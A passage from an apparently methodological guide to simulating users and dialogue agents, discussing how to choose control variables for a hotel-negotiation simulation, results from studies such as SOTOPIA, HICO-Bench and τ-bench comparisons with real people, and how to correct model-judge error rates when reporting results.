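One could try to correct for this by weighting each simulated conversation by how much more or less likely it would be with real users. But these weights multiply from turn to turn. If the mismatch at every turn has a variance of at least η, the variance of the weights after T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. In the example η is 0.125, and if every turn had the same mismatch, the bound would reach 1.03 after six turns. A few conversations would then count for far more than the rest. Testing a different assistant need not create such a mismatch if the assistants differ only in ways that don't change the label's probability, such as their spelling, although Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that it always does.

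### Three remedies

**Traits fixed beforehand.** The author uses only controls settled before the first message, such as the user's age, initial request or familiarity with computers. The assistant can't affect these, so every fraction in the theorem equals 1. But if a model infers that a user is "easily frustrated" from a conversation with an unhelpful assistant, that trait partly reflects the assistant's behavior.

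Before each message, the simulator uses only the conversation so far to describe the user's current state, such as mood, mental effort and immediate intention. It then writes a message that fits that state. In training, the labelling model also reads each conversation only up to the turn it is labelling. With this method, the author can no longer dictate how the conversation ends.

To recover some control, Tennenholtz and colleagues combine these two remedies. The author sets a starting state z₀ and a profile c, which describes how the user reacts. At each turn, one component draws a new state and another writes the message:

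P(zₜ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, c), then P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ)

An author might specify a customer who starts calm and grows less patient with each misunderstanding. Similarly, the child agent in the parent–teenager simulator starts out resistant and opens up when asked good questions.

**Conditioning on the assistant under test.** The simulator also receives the new assistant's system prompt, or a summary of how it behaves, and learns in training how users respond to different kinds of assistant. This information is meant to match the label to the right assistant, but no customer has it. An author who uses it should therefore check that the simulated user reacts to what the assistant has said and not to its description.

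### Results on two datasets

The first test used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The simulators received either a summary of the whole conversation, a profile of the user's traits, a state generated at each turn, or nothing.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Turns | Words per turn | Very detailed requests | Refined the request step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 113.3 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
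| Trained model, no control | 3.55 | 85.6 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Prompted model, summary | 8.62 | 68.5 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Trained model, summary | 7.37 | 81.4 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained model, traits | 5.19 | 95.1 | 14.1% | 29.1% |
| Trained model, state at each turn | 4.78 | 109.5 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

People often discover what they want by seeing a first attempt, but a simulator that has read a summary of the whole conversation can ask for everything at once. Limiting the length of the prompted simulator's conversations reduced them to an average of 4.45 turns, but 38.2% still contained very detailed requests.

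Among the trained models, the one that generated a state at each turn came closest to people in conversation length. It did not remove the other distortions, although Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest it did. Its requests were still nearly twice as likely as people's to be very detailed. Traits did better on that measure, but the researchers had extracted them from complete conversations, so they may have revealed some of the outcome.

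Prompted simulators also followed their profiles more closely than the people the profiles described. A judge model scored the simulators 0.90 for matching a profile and the real users 0.72, and scores from another company's judge model showed the same pattern. A high score for following instructions can therefore mean that the simulated user is a caricature.

The second dataset extends *ConvApparel* (2026), a collection of conversations between shoppers and recommenders. Tennenholtz and colleagues added conversations in which people shopped for shoes with assistants of different styles, trained simulators on nine of these assistants, and tested them on four others. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn and showed negative sentiment in 11.9% of conversations. The standard simulator, trained with labels from whole conversations, wrote 25.4 words per turn and showed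 negative sentiment in 26.8% of conversations. A simulator with both turn-by-turn states and the assistant's system prompt wrote 11.8 words per turn and showed negative sentiment in 12.2%.

The researchers also compared how much total word count varied between conversations. The standard simulator's variance was 1.76 times that of people at two turns and 7.19 times at six or more. With turn-by-turn states alone, the ratio rose from 1.14 to 1.44, and with both the states and the system prompt it stayed between 0.99 and 1.07. The growth fits the second theorem, but word counts are only a stand-in for the weights, and the confidence interval for the 7.19 estimate runs from 1.18 to 16.27.

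The practical difference was clearest in a de-escalation test, in which the researchers ran 500 conversations with each of the four assistants and counted how many users became frustrated.

| Assistant | People | Told "ends frustrated" | Average reactions | Low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy, dry expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
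| Distracted, enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Tennenholtz and colleagues criticise the outcome label for producing about six times the human rate of frustration. This is a little unfair, since the label specifies frustrated users. A more serious fault is that the rate is almost the same for every assistant, which makes the test useless for comparing them. Simulated users with low patience did distinguish between the assistants, but nobody measured how impatient people respond to these four assistants, so there is no human figure to check the 38.6% against.

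### Choosing controls for the hotel

A rule for choosing control variables follows from both cases. The author may give a speaker what its character would know, and traits or habits settled before the first message. After that, the speaker's state should depend only on what has happened in the conversation so far. The author should measure a variable instead of setting it if its value would change when the other speaker behaved differently, because it is then a result of the conversation.

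| Possible control | Does it pass? | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's limit is $200 | Yes, the customer decided this before calling | Give it to the customer agent only |
| The clerk can go down to $190 | Only for the clerk | Give it to the hotel agent only |
| The customer leaves after a second offer above the limit | Yes, it is a habit | Give it to the customer agent |
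| The customer is annoyed | Only as a starting mood | Update it after each of the clerk's messages |
| "Difficult customer", from last year's calls | Doubtful, since last year's clerk may have been the difficulty | Replace it with a specific habit |
| The customer walks away | No, it depends on the clerk's offers | Count how often it happens |

The customer does not need to be told in advance about the price objection in the specification, because a list price of $240 and a limit of $200 give them a reason to object. The author can influence the ending in the same way. A deal is possible if the clerk's lowest price is $190, but the customer should walk away if it is $210.

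To get examples of one ending, an author can also generate many conversations and keep the ones that end that way. This works only if the ending is fairly common. When Tennenholtz and colleagues tried it with detailed user profiles, even the best of 512 conversations matched the profile poorly. The selected conversations also can't show how often the ending occurs.

Varying the clerk's lowest price is an easy way to test for leaks. The author runs the same customer agent many times against a clerk who can go down to $190 and one who must stop at $210. Any booking with the second clerk means an agent broke its limit. If the customer walks away equally often from both, the customer's prompt may be determining the ending, or the first clerk may never be offering its lowest price. Reading a few failed negotiations with the first clerk would show which.

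## Testing whether a simulated conversation did what was specified

The two-clerk test can show that the customer's prompt is not deciding the ending, but a conversation that passes it may still be stilted, out of order or unlike anything a hotel guest would say. Researchers usually make several claims about a simulation, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. CAMEL's voters compared finished answers and the Smallville judges ranked interview answers, so neither group could have noticed a conversation that departed from its specified course.

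### A measure for each claim

| Claim | What to measure | How to check it in the hotel talk |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Which of two transcripts people prefer, without seeing the specification | People compare them side by side |
| In role | Share of conversations in which a speaker takes over the other's job | A model judge, with people reading a sample |
| In character | Share of lines that fit the description and the earlier lines | A model judge that has both |
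| On course | Share of conversations with the required events in the required order | A judge that reads only the messages |
| Finished | Share that reach a permitted ending on terms both speakers accept | A program that compares the two speakers' records |
| Like real people | Difference between simulated and human rates of the same behaviour | People act out the same scenarios |

The author should choose the measures before generating any conversations, because it is easy to find a flattering one afterwards. They should then run the same scenarios with and without the feature under test, remove anything that reveals which version produced a transcript, and shuffle the transcripts before judging them. They should count conversations, not messages, since ten bad messages in one conversation often come from a single failure.

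The judge should not see the controller's log. A state machine's log shows the stages in order because the program does not advance otherwise, even if a customer's acceptance was mislabeled as an objection.

Settings such as formality or focus need a different check. Li and Gupta gave human and model judges only the transcript and had them infer the values the author had set. If readers can't tell a "resistance 1" customer from a "resistance 3" customer, the setting has no effect they can see.

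### SOTOPIA's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the source of the antique chair and party guest examples in the previous section, also introduced a set of separate scores. It combines 90 scenarios with 40 characters to make 450 tasks. Each agent knows the scenario, its own profile and its private goal. What it knows about the other character depends on their relationship, with friends seeing everything except secrets and strangers seeing nothing. On its turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, act, do nothing or leave, and a conversation lasts at most 20 turns.

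A judge then scores each agent on seven scales. Crowd workers and GPT-4 rated the same 200 conversations. The last column shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score when models played the characters, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Score | Range | What it measures | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its goal | 0.71 |
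| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | How natural and in character it was | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide | 0.22 |

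GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human raters on goals but a poor one on secrets. When it disagreed with them, it usually gave higher scores. Its correlation with human ratings of believability fell to 0.27 when people played the characters, so it is a weak judge of whether simulated speakers are as believable as real ones.

The believability score also did not distinguish people from models. On the 20 hardest tasks, people talking to each other averaged 9.10 for believability and GPT-4 talking to people averaged 9.25, although their goal scores were 6.15 and 4.85. The believability scores were close even though GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, whereas a person in the same position opened at $400.

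### Successors and current scores

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) later trained agents on these GPT-4 ratings and had people verify the results, and *Sotopia-RL* (2025) turned the ratings into a reward for reinforcement learning. As with the persona judge described earlier, a score is weaker evidence about a model that has trained on it.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. On the hard tasks, *SocialRL* (2026) reports an average goal score of 5.09 for a model trained with the Sotopia-RL method, and *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports 3.00 for the same method. Changing only the conversation partner can make a difference this large. In *SocialRL*, the same model scored between 4.34 and 6.92 depending on its partner.

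*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HICO-Bench, the most useful successor for testing control, which is built from 180 everyday situations. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but only Maya knows whether she can. Each situation has two versions that differ in one such private fact, and no plan is right in both. An agent that ignores what its partner reveals therefore fails at least one version, much as a customer whose prompt fixes the ending would respond the same way to both clerks.

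After the conversation, each agent separately records the agreed plan. A program checks that the records match and satisfy both sides' private conditions, and a model judge checks that the conversation supports them. Kang and colleagues call a conversation that passes both checks a verified success. They also collected SOTOPIA's ratings for the same conversations. These are five of the 13 models:

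| Model | Goal score (0 to 10) | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |

Across all the models, 36% of the conversations with a goal score of 8 or more failed the verified check. GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its success rate is 30 points lower. Every model had the small Qwen3-8B as its partner, which may have caused some of the failures, so the percentages would probably change with a better partner.

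An author can use the same method with little effort. At the end of the hotel conversation, each agent records whether there is a booking, the night, the price and any extras. If the customer writes "$200 with breakfast" and the clerk writes "$200", the conversation has not finished successfully, even if it ended politely.

### Simulated speakers beside real ones

To find out whether simulated customers behave like real ones, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, the customer-service test that preceded τ²-Bench. They had 451 people play the customer in its 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same assistant. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in these ways:

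| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

When something went wrong, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators tended to suggest a different approach. The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words, so the figures are approximate, and some of the suggestions did not follow an error by the assistant.

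Other comparisons found similar differences in tone. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), simulated users were always polite and mostly formal, while people were usually neutral and used casual and formal language about equally. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found more hedging and face-saving in simulated users' messages than in real customers' messages, which were mostly about practical problems with their orders.

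People also misunderstand, interrupt and dodge questions, so a simulated conversation in which nobody does is unrealistic. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, gave models 30 turns from real meetings and debates and had them write the next 30. They counted how often ten such behaviours occurred and compared the counts with those in the real continuation. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced far fewer of these behaviours than people did.

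When models were told to include the behaviours as often as in the preceding conversation, they produced too many. Models trained on human conversations also produced too many, mainly repetition and padding. An author can therefore make a simulated argument more heated without making it more realistic, so a test has to measure how far several behaviours are from their human rates. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a customer prompt using their own findings, some behaviours became closer to people's, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

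### What a poor simulated user does to the assistant's score

The assistant in that study completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, probably because simulators volunteer their details and cooperate when the assistant makes mistakes.

The choice of simulator can also change an assistant's measured success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant in τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed simulators between testing two assistants could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the assistant.

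Similar average success rates can hide larger differences on particular groups of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues had people attempt 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They had set the levels by how often the assistant succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always, so its average with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States, its average was 45.2%. But it succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of the difference on the tasks it had always failed, because the assistant can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

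The simulator was less accurate for some groups of people. Weighted across the difficulty levels, the assistant's success rate with simulated customers was off by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Simulated customers also led to different kinds of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and blamed the assistant alone in 48.9% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of the human ones. With people, the cause was more often something the customer had misunderstood or left out. A developer who reads only simulated failures would miss many of the problems that real customers cause.

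### Why a fixed history is a poor test

A way to test a role-playing agent that takes less work is to give every model the same opening, usually a dialogue that someone else wrote, and score how well it continues. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* that the score then depends on the opening as well as the model. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's lines and the plot, and wrote a better and a worse version of the character's earlier lines. Four models then continued each one. Compared with the original history, the better one raised the models' average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by 0.13.

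These effects are small and come from only five conversations, and the researchers accept that the ranking of models may stay the same. A stronger objection is that the model skips the part of the conversation where it might have failed. A customer agent that would reveal its $200 limit in its second message will seem able to keep it secret if the test begins at the tenth message of a well-conducted negotiation. Kamoi and colleagues' test also begins with 30 human turns, so it may make the models look more human than they would in a conversation they generated from the start.

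Zhu and colleagues instead let each model hold whole conversations with simulated users trained on about 1,000 messages from each of five people. To test these simulators, they showed a model judge a person's real next message alongside a simulated one and asked which was human. The judge chose the simulated message 56.1% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulated message came from a model with only a prompt, the judge chose it 18.0% of the time.

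In free conversation, each model gets a slightly different test, so the author needs more runs to average out chance differences. A fixed history still suits a narrow question, such as what the customer does when the clerk offers $220 with breakfast.

### Where model judges go wrong

Model judges can be too generous. On short rating scales, GPT-5.1 scored the τ-bench assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the people who had talked to it did.

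Language model judges can also rank conversations well but miscount the problems in them, so a correlation with human judgments isn't enough to justify reporting a rate. In the study by Kamoi and colleagues, the judge, o4-mini, agreed with people fairly well about which conversations contained more unclear statements (a correlation of 0.67). But it found 42 unclear statements where people found about 10 on average, and only 12 interruptions where people found 33.

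Even people disagree on the answers to some questions. The human readers' counts of misunderstandings, for example, had a correlation of 0.001 between readers. When people disagree this much, the author needs a clearer definition of what is being measured before worrying about the judge.

A general rubric may also miss what a particular person likes. Zhu and colleagues tested whether judges could predict which of two replies a user had rated higher. Judges using a general rubric were right 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When they used a rubric built from that user's earlier ratings, with the user's next message as extra evidence, they were right 61.3% of the time.

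Program checks are also limited to the conditions their author wrote down. Among τ-bench conversations that the program scored as failures, the human participants judged 70.6% to be successes.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, its errors can be estimated and removed. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's work in 1978 on imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Let

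- θ be the true share of conversations that followed the order,
- p be the share that the judge passes,
- q₁ be the chance that the judge passes a conversation that did follow the order, and
- q₀ be the chance that it fails one that did not.

The judge passes some good conversations and, by mistake, some bad ones:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving this for θ gives

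θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

To estimate q₁ and q₀, people label a sample of conversations that the judge has also judged. The denominator measures how informative the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge is right 60% of the time on both kinds of conversation, the denominator is 0.2, so the correction makes any margin of error five times as wide.

### A worked test

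Suppose we simulate the example hotel conversation 100 times with the state machine controlling it and 100 times without. A judge reads each conversation and decides whether the greeting, price objection, counter-offer and decision came in that order.

| Measure | With controller | Without controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a booking or a walk-away | 93 | 93 | 0 ± 7 points |
| Followed the order, according to the judge | 78 | 41 | 37 ± 13 points |
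| Followed the order, after correction | 85% | 39% | 46 ± 16 points |

The margins are 95% intervals. For the second row, the calculation is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) = 0.126

or about 13 points, so the data fit a true difference in the judge's pass rates of anywhere from 24 to 50 points.

Suppose people's labels show that the judge is right 90% of the time both for conversations that followed the order and for those that did not. The corrected rates are then

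(0.78 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85

(0.41 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.31 / 0.8 = 0.39

The judge's errors made the groups look more alike than they were, because it failed some good conversations in the first group and passed many bad ones in the second. The margin of 16 is calculated as if the 90% were exact. If the 90% were estimated from 50 labelled conversations of each kind, the margin would be about 17.

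Completion rates did not differ between the groups, and they also revealed little of the echoing described earlier. Without the controller, 93 conversations reached an ending but only about 39 followed the specified order, so at least 54 ended properly without following it.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where this assumption failed. Two judges marked biology answers from two models, and both judged one model's answers much less accurately than the other's. Using one correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In the hotel test, the controller's transcripts might look so orderly that the judge passes more of the bad ones. The judge would have to pass about 70% of the bad conversations in that group, compared with 10%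 in the other, for the whole difference to disappear. That seems unlikely here, but a much smaller gap between the judge's error rates could reverse a difference of five points.

Fiedler's remedy is to label a sample from each group and compare the judge's accuracy between them. Bad conversations are rare in the controller group, so finding 50 of them would take more than 300 conversations. The whole test has only 200, so people could read them all. A model judge becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of conversations.

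### Baselines

The group without a controller is a fair baseline only if its prompts contain the same four stages in the same order. Otherwise the test compares using a controller to giving no instructions about the stages, and a sentence in the prompt might have worked as well as the controller. The therapy simulator's baseline had this weakness.

For a claim about real people, the baseline is people in the same scenario. A second group of people is also useful, because people differ from each other. In the τ-bench comparison, separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 for resemblance to one another, so the realistic target for a simulator was about 93. The best simulator scored 76.0.

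A test of an assistant should use at least two different simulators. Zhou and colleagues also suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking of assistants stays the same.

### The minimum report

A reader should expect the report on a simulation to include:

- the specification, the full prompts and what each speaker could see
- the models that played the speakers, the controller and the judge, with their versions
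- the number of conversations started, including those that crashed or reached the message limit
- a separate result for each claim, with its margin of error
- the judge's accuracy on conversations that people labelled, for each group, and the rates before and after correction
- the baselines, with human figures for any claim about real people
- some complete transcripts chosen at random, including failures
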